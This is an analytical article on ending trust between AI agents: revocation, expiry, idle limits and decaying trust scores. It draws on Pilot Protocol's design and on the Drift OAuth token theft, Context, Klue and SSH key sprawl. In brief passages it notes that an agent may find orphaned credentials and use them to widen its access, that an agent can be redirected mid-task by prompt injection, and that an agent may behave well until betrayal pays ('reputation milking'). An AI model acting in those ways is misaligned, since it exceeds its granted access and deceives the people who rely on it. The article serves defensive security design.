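# Revoking Trust or Letting It Fade in Networks of AI Agents

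## How trust between agents can end

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by using tools and exchanging messages with other programs. Agents increasingly work in groups, where one might book appointments and another send invoices, and each needs a rule for whose messages to act on. The web's older methods of establishing trust were designed for fairly static services run by people. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, argue that with agents, deciding whom to trust shifts from human oversight to protocol design.

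Agents need rules for when to stop trusting another agent as well as when to start, and engineers have given less thought to stopping. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), a paper on withdrawing agents' permissions, describes setting up a chain of authority between agents as the easy half of the problem and dismantling it as the other half. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which works on digital identity standards, listed ad hoc allowlists and weak revocation paths among current failures of "trust governance", which it distinguished from flaws in encryption or token formats. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) still lists how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys among its open questions.

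Broadly, a network can keep trust in force until someone withdraws it, or let it run out through time, silence or a lack of fresh evidence.

### A scheduling agent and a billing agent

Suppose a clinic runs two agents. The scheduling agent keeps the calendar. The billing agent sends invoices and asks the scheduling agent to release an appointment when the patient has not paid a deposit. When the clinic installs the billing agent, the scheduling agent saves a setting to accept requests from the billing agent. That setting is a *trust tie*, a lasting record that one agent accepts messages, requests or work from another.

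The billing agent also has to look up appointments, so the clinic's administrator gives it permission to read the calendar. This permission is called a *grant*. The grant here is a token, a string of characters that the agent presents with each request, but it could also be a key, a certificate or a rule in a settings file. The calendar server checks the token before it answers, which makes the server the *verifier*. If the billing agent then gives a reminder agent a weaker token that allows access only to names and phone numbers, it passes on some of its own authority, which is called a *delegation*.

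Jøsang (2007) points out in *Trust and Reputation Systems* that trust of this kind has a direction and a scope. The scheduling agent relies on the billing agent for information about deposits, but has no reason to rely on it to judge which patient is most urgently ill. The billing agent might not rely on the scheduling agent for anything.

Finally, the scheduling agent may keep a *trust score* for the billing agent, a number that estimates how reliable the billing agent is and changes with its record. If 38 of the billing agent's last 40 requests turned out to be correct, the score could be 0.95.

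### Trust as permission and trust as estimate

People use the word "trust" for both the token that grants access and the score that predicts behaviour, which causes a good deal of confusion. *A Survey of Trust in Computer Science and the Semantic Web* (Artz and Gil, 2007) divides the research the same way, into policy-based trust, where a party gains access by showing enough credentials, and reputation-based trust, where others use a party's past behaviour to predict what it will do next.

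Jøsang makes a similar distinction using the example of a worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. In a fire drill, a person refuses to climb down it. In a real fire, the same person uses it. The person's estimate of the rope's strength ("reliability trust") is the same in both cases, but the decision to depend on it ("decision trust") changes because staying inside is now more dangerous. Reliability comes in degrees, while the decision is usually yes or no. For the clinic, a score of 0.95 might be high enough to release a flu-jab appointment but too low to cancel surgery.

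A grant ends at a particular moment, after which the verifier refuses the token. But a trust score declines gradually, and the decline has no effect unless a rule, such as "ignore requests from any agent below 0.7", ties the score to a permission.

One published design shows the slide in figures. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a separate score for each agent in each subject, with 0.5 as the starting value for an agent that has no record. When an agent goes quiet, its score moves back towards 0.5 and covers half the remaining distance every 30 days:

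$$T_{\text{now}} = 0.5 + (T_{\text{last}} - 0.5)\cdot 2^{-t/30}$$

where *t* is the number of days since the last update. A billing agent that stood at 0.9 would stand at 0.7 after one silent month, 0.6 after two and 0.55 after three. With a cut-off just above 0.7 it would lose its access within a month, having done nothing wrong. The formula also works upwards. An agent with a dismal 0.2 climbs to 0.35 after a silent month, so silence wipes out bad records along with good ones. The same design treats thin records with caution. For high-stakes decisions it replaces the raw fraction with a statistical lower bound, under which 9 correct results out of 10 count as about 0.60 and 90 out of 100 as about 0.83.

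*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies trust scores to skills, the add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. Without an update, a package's score halves about every 69 days, falling towards zero. Unmaintained code accumulates unpatched flaws, so neglect is a warning sign. An update triggers a new assessment with current data. An inactive party should therefore drift to "untrusted" if it gets worse when left unattended, and to "unknown" otherwise.

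### Who has to act

*Revocation* is a deliberate act that ends a trust tie or grant before it would otherwise end. Someone has to notice a problem, decide that it justifies revocation, and tell every verifier. A *permanent tie*, which is a tie or grant with no end date, can end only by revocation. In Pilot Protocol, a live network of agents, ties last until someone revokes them.

Under *expiry*, a grant ends automatically at a set time unless someone renews it. Someone must therefore decide to keep the grant, rather than decide to end it. Choosing how long a grant lasts involves a trade-off that engineers can express as a formula.

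A grant can also lapse through disuse. Each use restarts the countdown, so the grant ends only if the agent leaves it unused for the full period. TAMU-CC's *AC-2(3) Account Management*, a university policy, requires the university to disable an account within 24 hours once it has been inactive for 180 days.

Finally, trust can end when a trust score falls as its evidence ages. This and disuse are both kinds of *decay*, the weakening of trust through time, silence or lack of new evidence. Decay is normally gradual, but an idle limit is a crude version in which silence has no effect until the limit is reached.

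| How trust ends | What ends it | Who must act to end it | Who must act to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | A decision | Someone who has noticed a problem | Nobody |
| Expiry | A date fixed in advance | Nobody, if the verifier checks the date | Someone who renews the grant |
| Lapse through disuse | An unbroken silence | Nobody, if the verifier tracks use | The trusted agent, by using the grant |
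| Falling trust score | Old or bad evidence | Someone who has set a cut-off | Whoever supplies fresh, good results |

Real systems use several of these at once. OAuth is the common standard that lets a person give one program access to data held by another without sharing a password. The program holds a "refresh token", which it periodically exchanges for short-lived access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft extension to the standard, proposes that the server tell the program two time limits, one for the whole grant and one for how long the program may hold a refresh token without exchanging it.

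In a clinic version of the draft's worked example, the administrator grants the billing agent calendar access for 10 days, and the server requires an exchange at least every 7 days. On day 0, the agent learns that it has 10 days of access and may be idle for 7. If it makes an exchange on day 2, the idle allowance resets to 7 days, while the remaining access is 8 days. If it makes one on day 7, both figures are 3 days, because the idle allowance is not allowed to outlast the grant. If it makes no exchange until day 8, the server refuses access, even though two days of the original grant remain. A user may also withdraw access before either limit is reached, and Watson requires programs to handle this at any time, even if the server has announced no end date.

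NIST's catalogue of security controls uses a similar mixture for ordinary user accounts. Its control *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*, reproduced by CSF Tools, requires organisations to disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, violate policy or have been idle too long. The control's title in the previous revision mentioned only inactive accounts.

### Stale trust

Trust between people can fade without any rule. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) describes weak and moderate ties that fade when contact stops, and strong ties that survive even bad encounters. Trust written into a settings file does not weaken with time, so software is prone to *stale trust*, which is trust still in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. Stale trust has three sources.

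Sometimes the trusted agent has changed. An attacker may have taken over the billing agent, its vendor may have swapped in a new language model, or another company may have bought the vendor. The agent's name and token are the same, so the verifier sees no difference. Hu and Rong recommend reassessing an agent whenever it gets new model weights, changes owner or suffers a security incident, and monitoring it more closely for a period after any major update. They also warn that a malicious message in its input can redirect a language-model agent mid-task, even if the agent has an excellent record.

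In other cases the agent is the same but the purpose has ended. The clinic stops taking deposits in June, but the billing agent can still read the calendar in December. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, finds that researchers have built mechanisms to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them as circumstances change or to let them expire with age. An agent can therefore hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually without anything in the system registering the lapse. The imbalance extends to stored information in general: 200 of the works deal with writing it into an agent's lasting state, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rolling back decisions that relied on it. *Always-On Agents* describes its collection as a map of the field and not a full census,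 so the proportions matter more than the exact figures.

Sometimes nobody remembers the tie. The administrator who set up the reminder agent has left and the clinic has changed its texting service, but the old token still works. A tie that is still valid but has gone unused for some time is a *dormant tie*. Owners of inactive accounts may not notice when an intruder starts using them, according to the federal requirement in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*. Agents make dormant ties more common. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, observes that organisations commonly deploy short-lived agents without always realising that the credentials should be short-lived too. It adds that an agent looking for a way to reach its goal may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain wider access.

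Dormant and stale are separate properties. An audit agent that reads a clinic's books once a year is dormant for eleven months, but the clinic still has good reason to trust it. A hijacked billing agent that sends forty requests a day is active but stale, because the clinic no longer has good reason to trust it.

### Keeping trust too long, dropping it too early

Any rule for ending trust can leave authority with agents that should have lost it. This is called *under-revocation* when the failure lies in how someone withdraws access. Whoever controls the agent, or finds its forgotten token, can still do everything the original grant allowed. A rule can also take authority from agents that should have kept it, which is called *over-revocation* and stops work for no good reason.

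Revoking trust can also cause false alarms. Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, reported that GoDaddy had revoked 403,643 web certificates because of a documentation error. Browsers use these files to confirm that a site is genuine, so they began warning visitors to government and other sites of danger when there was no attacker.

Expiry can do similar damage when someone forgets to renew. *EX1464935* (Born's Tech and Windows World, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 customers found Outlook could no longer connect to Microsoft 365, and that error messages pointed to a certificate Microsoft had failed to renew. Watson expects such interruptions to fall hardest on programs that run in the background and rely on a user's calendar or inbox. Many agents work this way, and the user who could renew their access is not at the screen when it runs out.

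Too little trust does harm even when no grant ends. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put language models into a survival game in which checking a teammate's answer costs a coin, acting on a wrong answer is fatal, and a round in which nobody acts kills one player at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash never learned to stop checking. In the games with an unreliable partner, it survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody acted. The two models differ in general ability as well as in how readily they trust, and the game is designed to punish delay, so the size of the gap would not carry over to a clinic.

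### The blind spots of disuse and revocation

Suppose an attacker takes over the billing agent and has it copy the calendar while it keeps handling its usual invoices. Every request restarts the idle clock, so trust in the agent doesn't decay through disuse and the agent still looks trustworthy.

The trust score may not reveal the problem either. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, results change a score only when someone outside the agent has judged them, and the invoices are all correct, so they give no reason to lower it. Hu and Rong call the deliberate version "reputation milking", in which an agent behaves well until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. Revocation would end the trust at once, but the administrator has no reason to revoke anything because nobody has noticed a problem.

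A fixed expiry date would at least end the access without anyone having to suspect an attack, unless the attacker can renew it. An attacker can do so easily if the server renews access for any agent that presents the old token. Requiring a person to confirm the purpose, or checking that the agent is still running the same software under the same owner, may prevent this.

The reminder agent's forgotten token is the reverse case. No one will revoke it because no one remembers it exists, but an idle limit will shut it off automatically if it stays unused. Each use restarts the limit, so if the limit is 180 days, an intruder who uses the token once on day 179 keeps it valid for another 180 days.

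## Pilot Protocol, where trust lasts until revoked

Pilot Protocol is an open-source network that lets AI agents contact one another directly over the internet. Vulture Labs, a San Francisco company, develops and operates it. Agents are private by default, so one agent can look up another's location or connect to it only if the two have a trust tie or belong to the same group.

A program called a daemon runs beside each agent and handles its traffic. A central server, the registry, assigns addresses and keeps a list of ties. *Pilot Protocol* (Teodor, 2026) sets out the rules as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. The draft was an independent submission with a six-month term, and it expired on 8 October 2026.

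### How two agents form a tie

Suppose a clinic's billing agent wants to send claims to an insurer's agent. The billing agent sends a handshake request containing its identity number, its public key and a justification, such as "I need to submit patient claims". It signs the request with a private key that only it should hold, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If the insurer's agent is private, the billing agent can't contact it directly, so the registry holds the request until the insurer's agent collects it.

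In both Teodor's draft and the code documentation, Pilot Protocol's *handshake* (2026), the signature covers only the word "handshake" and the two agents' identity numbers. It proves who is asking whom but doesn't cover the justification, so someone who took over the registry could rewrite the reason and the signature would still be valid. Pilot Protocol's *Trust Model*, a company blog post, nevertheless describes the justification as a signed statement of intent that auditors can use.

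What happens next depends on how the two agents already stand to each other:

- **Mutual request.** If the insurer's agent has independently asked for a tie with the billing agent, the tie forms automatically.
- **Shared network.** The tie also forms automatically if both agents belong to the same network, a group whose members can already contact one another. The global network that every agent joins does not count.
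- **Manual approval.** Otherwise the request waits until the insurer's operator approves or rejects it.

Operators can loosen these rules. One setting approves every incoming request, and the company's public demonstration agent accepts newcomers within seconds, according to the software's main guide, Pilot Protocol (2026).

Approval creates a record in two places. The registry stores only a pair of identity numbers, according to the documentation of its code, *trust* (2026). Each agent's own machine also stores the partner's public key, the time of approval, whether both sides requested trust, and the shared network if there was one. Neither record has a field for an end date, the last use or the justification. An operator who reviews the list a year later can see how old a tie is, but not whether anyone still uses it or why it exists. A short script could remove every tie past a certain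 age, but it could not identify the unused ones from these records.

### What revocation does

Either side can end a trust relationship alone with one command, which deletes the partner from the local list, closes any open connection and notifies both the registry and the partner. Under Teodor's draft, revocation stops communication immediately. According to Pilot Protocol's user documentation, *Trust & Handshakes*, notice to the partner is "best-effort", meaning the software tries to deliver it but does not guarantee delivery.

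A lost notice leaves the two sides with different records. If the clinic revokes the tie while the insurer's machine is offline, the insurer's agent may go on listing the billing agent as trusted and sending it messages. The clinic's daemon drops them without replying, as Pilot Protocol's *Networks* explains, so the insurer can't tell a revocation from a crash. This mismatch used to be routine because revocation took effect only on the side that issued it. The company changed that in April 2026, in an update announced in Pilot Protocol's *Strict FIFO task pipeline and propagating trust revocation* (2026).

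Revocation also had a more serious flaw, which the company described in a March 2026 audit of its own system, Pilot Protocol's *Enterprise Private Networks*. The registry withheld a private agent's location from strangers, but the agent's daemon accepted connections from anyone who already knew it. A former partner often would, and could reconnect after its trust was revoked. The company rated this its most critical gap and planned a check on every incoming connection. Its documentation now describes such a check.

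Even with the check, a revoked agent can regain access through a shared network. The daemon admits any sender that is either a trusted partner or a member of a common network, so revoking trust does not cut off an agent on the same network. In April 2026 the company used Pilot Protocol's *Changelog* (2026) to announce 30 open networks that any agent can join without a handshake. If the clinic's agent belongs to one of them, an agent it has revoked could join and reach it again. The revoked agent could even become a trusted partner again, because sharing a network triggers automatic approval. The published rules make no exception for revoked agents, and the March audit found that the system had no block list.

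The audit also found no way to revoke an agent everywhere at once. If an attacker takes over the billing agent, each of its partners has to remove it by hand. The company called this inadequate for more than a handful of agents and planned a single administrator command that would revoke an agent everywhere. An administrator can already expel an agent from a shared network in one step, but the agent keeps its one-to-one ties with the members.

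### Connections time out, ties do not

Under Teodor's draft, a connection closes after 120 seconds without activity so that the system reclaims stale connections promptly. Invitations to the company's enterprise networks lapse after 30 days. Trust ties survive restarts and have no stated time limit. If the billing agent sends its last claim on Monday, the connection closes about two minutes later, but a year later the agent can open a new one without asking anybody.

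The trust tie is attached to a cryptographic key. Each agent can save its key to disk and return after a restart with the same identity and address, so the tie outlasts a change of model, instructions or owner. Hu and Rong advise reassessing an agent after such changes, but Pilot's rules include no such step.

Pilot's software adds a file to an agent's settings that tells the agent when to use the network. By default, the file changes only when the operator runs an update. In automatic mode, the software fetches the current version from a public code repository every 15 minutes. Pilot Protocol warns that anyone who compromised the repository could influence agents' behaviour. Because trust lasts until revoked, the altered agents would keep all their trust links.

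The registry carries a similar risk. Teodor acknowledges that an attacker who controlled it could replace an agent's public key and impersonate the agent. Because trust doesn't expire, the impostor could gain the trust of every partner that had accepted the agent and never revoked that trust.

### The network in February 2026

The best data on Pilot's ties come from *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026), which covers the registry as of 11 February 2026. The network then had 626 agents, most of them built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Messages are encrypted, so Calin could see which agents had ties but not what they sent.

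There were 1,567 ties between different agents, or about five per agent. The most common number of ties was three. The best-connected agent had 39, and the next two had 29 and 28. Chains of ties joined 412 agents, or 65.8%, into one large component, while 66 agents had no tie to any other agent.

The registry also listed 401 agents as trusting themselves, which made up about a fifth of the trust ties on the list. Calin points out that these ties do nothing, since an agent can always reach itself, and suggests that tests or setup scripts may have created them. Pilot Protocol's *How Hundreds of Agents Autonomously Adopted Pilot* says that agents used them to check their own connections. The count of 39 includes any tie the agent had with itself, so the true number of partners may be 38.

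The registry gave Calin a snapshot with no historical data, so the study could not track when ties ended, and it leaves the half-life of a tie for future work. Calin also could not tell active ties from dormant ones. Calin works for Vulture Labs, which has a commercial interest in showing a thriving network.

The only published revocation rate comes from a company blog post, Pilot Protocol's *Emergent Trust Networks*. It reports that agents had revoked fewer than 2% of ties, typically after a partner kept failing at its tasks. The post gives no count, period or method, and refers readers to the research paper for its statistics, but Calin had no data on ties ending. It also gives an impossible figure, that 41% of all possible ties exist in a community of 156 machine-learning agents. That would be nearly 5,000 ties, about three times as many as Calin counted in the entire network. The 2% figure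 therefore deserves little weight.

Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret. The network was a few weeks old, so most ties had had little time to become outdated. A low rate could also mean that partners were reliable or that nobody was checking.

The company could settle much of this. Its registry code counts revocations, and the log described in Pilot Protocol's *Enterprise Phase 3* records when each tie begins and ends, so the company could calculate how long ties last. But the public dashboard described in Pilot Protocol's *Polo* shows a live count of ties and not of revocations.

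Later figures mostly concern the network's size. Pilot Protocol's website put it at roughly 35,000 agents in mid-2026, and *The Web Was Built for Us. The Machines Want Their Own* (Beyatte, 2026) reported 250,000 at the end of July, though the two figures may not count the same thing. On 30 April the company dropped support for old versions of its software, after finding about 14,000 agents stuck on them. Those agents cannot rejoin until someone updates them by hand. The company's announcement does not mention deleting their dormant ties, so former partners may still have them on record.

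### How ties accumulate

A little arithmetic shows what permanence does to an agent over several years. The rates here are assumptions, not measurements of Pilot. Suppose an agent adds one tie a week and 1% of its ties end each week. The number of ties after *t* weeks is

$$n_t = 100\,(1 - 0.99^{t})$$

Growth slows as the total approaches 100 ties, because removing 1% of 100 each week cancels the one tie the agent gains. With no removal, the total keeps rising by 52 a year.

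If ties had formed evenly over four weeks, the average tie would have been two weeks old, so the company's total loss of 2% would work out to roughly 1% a week at most.

But the formula gives every tie the same chance of ending. If agents revoke partners for failing at tasks, as the company reports, a dormant tie won't be revoked, because a partner with no tasks can't fail. Suppose each tie is used for ten weeks and then goes dormant, and the 1% weekly risk applies only during those ten weeks. About 90% of ties would survive that period and then remain permanently.

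| Time | No removal | 1% of all ties end weekly | 1% weekly, only while in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 52 ties | 41 ties | 48 ties |
| 2 years | 104 ties | 65 ties | 95 ties |
| 5 years | 260 ties | 93 ties | 236 ties |

In the last column, revocation works as intended, but the agent still has 236 ties after five years and uses only about ten of them.

The 1% rule works less well for highly connected agents. An agent that gains five ties a week would settle near 500 ties, rather than 100. According to the company's blog, well-connected agents also appear more reliably in searches and so attract more requests. If an agent gains new ties each week in proportion to those it already has, at a rate above 1%, the rule sets no limit on its total.

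Calin warns that a hijacked hub could affect a disproportionate share of the network. The company says privacy limits the damage, because an attacker who takes over one agent can reach only that agent's partners. This is a real protection when an agent has three ties, but it weakens as ties accumulate. In the five-year example, the attacker could reach 236 partners, most of which no longer have any business with the agent. Each partner would have to revoke its trust in the agent separately.

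Agents also have little reason to remove dormant ties. Keeping one takes almost no resources, since its connection closed long ago and only an entry in a file remains. The company suggests on its blog that agents limit their ties because each one brings messages and upkeep, which may be true of active ties.

### The case for permanent ties

Permanent ties need no renewal messages, but at this scale that saves very little traffic. Each agent signals the registry every 30 seconds to show that it is online, so 626 agents send 1.8 million signals a day. Renewing all 1,567 ties once a week would add about 224 renewals a day.

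Saving human attention matters more. If the best-connected agent's operator had to renew each of its ties manually every month, the operator would face more than one request a day and could easily start approving them without reading them.

Permanent ties also have an advantage when the registry fails, because they stay on file without renewal. The registry has a backup server, but it rejects all changes until an operator switches to it by hand. If ties were leases, which lapse unless someone renews them, any that needed renewal during the outage could end even though both agents were working normally.

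The strongest argument for keeping trust until it is revoked concerns partners that an agent rarely needs. A hospital's purchasing agent might contact a backup supplier only when the main one runs out of stock, perhaps once in three years. An idle limit would remove that tie long before the shortage. The supplier could be hard to find again, because the registry hides private agents from anyone without a tie or a common network. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that agents were struggling to find suitable partners as the network grew. During the shortage, the purchasing agent would have to send a new request and might have to wait for a person to approve it.

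Recording when an agent last used each tie would not distinguish the backup supplier from a contractor whose project ended three years ago, because both ties have gone unused for the same length of time. The justification for each tie would distinguish them, but Pilot's record of the tie does not include it.

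## Standing access that was stolen or forgotten: the Drift chat agent and SSH keys

Pilot Protocol's ties are too new to show what harm permanent trust can do over many years, but ordinary business software offers older evidence. Companies routinely give outside programs standing access to their records and then leave it in place. In August 2025, attackers used a collection of these access grants that they had stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites. Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams.

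### The theft from Drift

Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own clients. When an administrator approved the connection in Salesforce, Salesforce gave Drift a set of OAuth tokens. Drift kept these tokens in its Amazon cloud account.

According to notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers first got into the company's account on GitHub, where firms store program code, between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. Then they entered Drift's cloud account and copied the tokens. Salesloft does not say when they did this.

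From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence team, describes their method. The attackers counted the records of each type, such as client accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and exported them in bulk. They then searched the exports for passwords and keys to other systems, which people sometimes paste into support requests. Google's team believes collecting these credentials was the main aim. One stolen grant could therefore lead to others, and cancelling Drift's token did not disable a cloud key that the attackers had found in a support case.

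Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) reported possible unauthorised access to the data of "a small number of customers". Both accounts may be right, since 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers and Google's figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing.

Salesforce's servers accepted the requests because the tokens were genuine, and this kind of token works for anyone who presents it. Salesloft later pointed out that real Drift traffic comes only from a known set of internet addresses. Many of the attackers' addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. A verifier that checked the address as well as the token could have refused those requests even before the token expired.

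Salesforce says its own security teams detected unusual activity, while Salesloft said in its first notice that it had detected a problem in Drift. Neither company describes the signal that alerted it. On 20 August the two companies revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce, two days after the last theft that Google had identified. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March, almost five months before the tokens were revoked.

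### Sixteen days of revocation

The 20 August revocation covered only one of the products Drift could reach. Ending the rest of its access took several more steps.

| Date in 2025 | What ended | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce |
| By 28 August | Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace | Google |
| 28 August | Every connection between Salesforce and Salesloft's products | Salesforce |
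| 5 September | Drift itself, which went offline | Salesloft |
| No common date | Keys that customers had created themselves | Each customer |

Salesloft at first told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. Google then found that on 9 August the attackers had used Drift Email's tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens for those accounts may have stayed active for up to 19 days after the misuse before they were revoked.

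The API keys in the last row of the table were the hardest to deal with because Salesloft could not cancel them. Some customers had connected Drift to another product by creating a key, which is a fixed string, in that product and pasting it into Drift. Salesloft had to ask these customers to cancel their keys in each product. The software company Workday (2025) did not learn of the problem until 23 August, three days after the first revocation.

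Salesforce also cut off some access that turned out to be safe. On 28 August it disconnected Salesloft's main sales product along with Drift, and it restored the main product's connection on 7 September. Until then, customers could not use the product to import Salesforce records or log their sales activity, and their forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Mandiant eventually found no sign that the attackers had done more in that product than look around. This was over-revocation in hindsight, but Salesforce could not have known that on 28 August, when it knew only that someone had broken into Salesloft.

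### Tokens that outlast the product

SpyCloud, which sells protection against identity theft, had stopped using Drift before the attack. It still had to tell its clients that the incident had exposed data about their dealings with the company. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* reports that the company then disconnected the token that linked Drift to its Salesforce records.

Former customers can be exposed in this way because a refresh token, unlike a short-lived access token, may work for months or years. Suppose the clinic cancels its contract with the billing agent's vendor. The calendar server isn't a party to that contract, so it will keep accepting the token until someone revokes it there. If the vendor keeps its copy of the token, a thief who breaks into the vendor a year later can read the clinic's calendar.

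SpyCloud does not say how long before the theft it had stopped using Drift, or why the token remained. This single case also cannot show how many of the 700 organisations were former customers.

In 2026 a similar theft hit an office suite whose AI agents could act for users in their other applications. Context, a software company, had released the suite in June 2025. In March 2026 it found an intruder in the suite's cloud account, hired investigators and shut the product down. It learned only in April, with help from the web-hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied some users' tokens before the shutdown. According to Context's *Security Update* (2026), the intruder appears to have used one token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, because at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions.

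Vercel was not a customer of Context, so there was no contract whose end might have prompted someone to review the access. Vercel estimated that the wider theft may have affected hundreds of people across many organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). Closing a product does not by itself cancel the tokens that other services have issued to it. Context does not say whether the intruder entered Vercel's systems before or after the shutdown, so the shutdown may have made no difference.

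Context had known about the break-in for weeks but did not know that its customers' tokens had been stolen. A company that loses its customers' tokens has trouble detecting their misuse, because the misuse happens on another company's servers.

### Millions of unused keys

Connections between a company's own machines get even less attention. SSH (Secure Shell) is a standard way for one computer to log in to another and run commands. A backup program that copies files from 50 servers every night, for example, cannot stop to ask someone for a password, so an administrator creates a pair of keys. The program keeps the private key, and the administrator adds the public key to a list on each server. From then on, each server admits anyone who can prove they hold the private key.

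By default, an entry on the list has no end date. It need not include who added it or why, and it does not show when anyone last used it. Ylonen argues in *Challenges in Managing SSH Keys* that this design was great for small, informal installations but now causes serious problems in large ones.

Ylonen's company, SSH Communications Security, reports in *SSH Key Management* that it examined 500 business applications on 15,000 servers at an organisation with five million SSH logins a day. It found three million keys that opened working systems. About 90% of them, or 2.7 million, were no longer in use, and 10% gave root access, which is full control of a machine.

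The total works out at 200 keys per server, the top of the range of 8 to 200 that Ylonen gave for large organisations in *SSH User Key Management*, a 2013 presentation to internet engineers. The company gives no year for its count but mentions the figures alongside NIST guidance from October 2015, so they probably date from the 2010s and are a poor guide to how many unused keys companies have now.

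The sources are also not fully independent, because two of them rely on Ylonen, whose company sells software for managing keys and gains from alarming numbers. Ylonen, Turner and colleagues wrote the NIST guidance, *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, and Ylonen's company claims to have written most of it. Its abstract, which IT Business Edge reproduces, describes the security of SSH keys as "largely ignored to date". SANS Internet Storm Center's *It's 3pm 2 days after Christmas* warns that keys generally stay on a machine after their use ends and still give access, but it draws on a newspaper interview with Ylonen. The mechanism is simple enough to believe without the numbers, but the 90% figure describes only one organisation.

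### Why nobody removes them

An administrator who finds an old key usually can't tell what will stop working without it. Ylonen told TechTarget about a company that removed a key it still needed. The mistake blocked a big transaction, and staff had to hunt for the cause. If administrators at the organisation above deleted 2.7 million apparently unused keys and were right about 99.9% of them, they would still break 2,700 connections.

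Keys used only for rare jobs are harder to judge. Three months of login records from the spring will not show logins with a key that a program uses only to close the accounts each December.

The person who added the key might know its purpose, but may have changed jobs or left. *Automated Access Using SSH Keys* (Ylonen, 2013), a set of draft recommendations, lists keys that nobody ever changes and access that nobody properly ends among the resulting dangers. It proposes linking every key to a business process or application and removing keys for which no one can find a valid purpose, so whoever wants to keep a key has to justify it. Ylonen's company passes these decisions to the teams that run each application, since they are the most likely to know. But three million keys across 500 applications average 6,000 per application, and reviewing them is nobody's main job.

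An unused key, like a dormant tie in Pilot Protocol, takes almost no resources to keep. An administrator who deletes the wrong key may hear about it the same day, but will probably never hear about a dangerous key left in place. An intruder on one machine can search for private keys, which are stored in predictable places and begin with a recognisable line of text, and use them to log in to the next machine.

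Administrators would be less afraid of breaking things if they could reverse a removal. Ylonen's company can restore a key for a short time after it is deleted, which is how the company with the blocked transaction recovered. An administrator can then disable a doubtful key and wait for complaints. This works well for a nightly backup, but it fails for the December job if the key is removed in June and can be restored only until July.

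### What expiry would have changed

A 90-day idle limit would have disabled nearly all of the 2.7 million unused SSH keys without an administrator having to investigate them first, if the servers tracked each key's use. The December job's key would have needed an exemption.

A 30-day idle limit would have ended the access granted by SpyCloud's old Drift token if Drift's software stopped using the token after SpyCloud left, but it would have had no effect if the software went on exchanging the token automatically.

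Salesforce now requires such a limit. Under its *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps*, partner companies had until 11 May 2026 to accept a rule that ends a refresh token after 30 idle days. Tray.ai, which connects business applications to one another, introduced the limit on 7 May. On 6 June, exactly 30 days later, some of its customers' Salesforce connections failed. According to Tray.ai's *Degraded Application Performance* (2026), these customers had been using their access tokens continuously and so had not used their refresh tokens, which expired even though the connections were busy.

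To fix this, Tray.ai started refreshing every token in the background before the 30 days run out, whether or not the customer is using the connection. This prevents outages, but abandoned connections never look idle. Salesforce's instructions also suggest refreshing early to avoid having to ask for approval again.

Expiry would have done much less about access in active use. Drift was using its current customers' tokens in normal business, so an idle limit would not have touched them. A fixed limit would have ended some. Suppose every token ran out *L* days after a person approved it, and customers had given their approvals evenly over time. Of the tokens that an attacker copied on one day, the share still working *d* days later would be

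$$1 - \frac{d}{L} \quad \text{for } d \le L$$

With a 30-day limit, two thirds of the tokens copied on 8 August would still have worked on 18 August. With a seven-day limit, none would have worked by then, but 86% would have lasted through the first day, and a thief needs only enough time for one export. Either limit would have helped more if the attackers had copied the tokens in June and waited until August to use them, unless they could have gone back for new ones.

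A later theft shows how little time attackers may need. On 11 June 2026, a month after Salesforce's deadline, attackers collected customers' tokens from Klue, which supplies information about business competitors. They got in with a previously compromised GitHub token that still worked. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that Salesforce raised the alarm the next day and that Klue replaced its credentials that morning. The attackers had begun querying customers' records before Klue alerted its customers on 13 June, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026). For expiry to stop attackers this fast, a token would have to last only hours. Only software can renew grants that often, as it does for the short-lived certificates that websites increasingly use. But an intruder inside the vendor's systems could copy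 each new token as it arrived.

A copied SSH key raises the same problem, since the thief's logins would mix with the program's. A one-year limit would eventually shut both out, but the organisation would have to renew about 820 of its 300,000 active keys a day.

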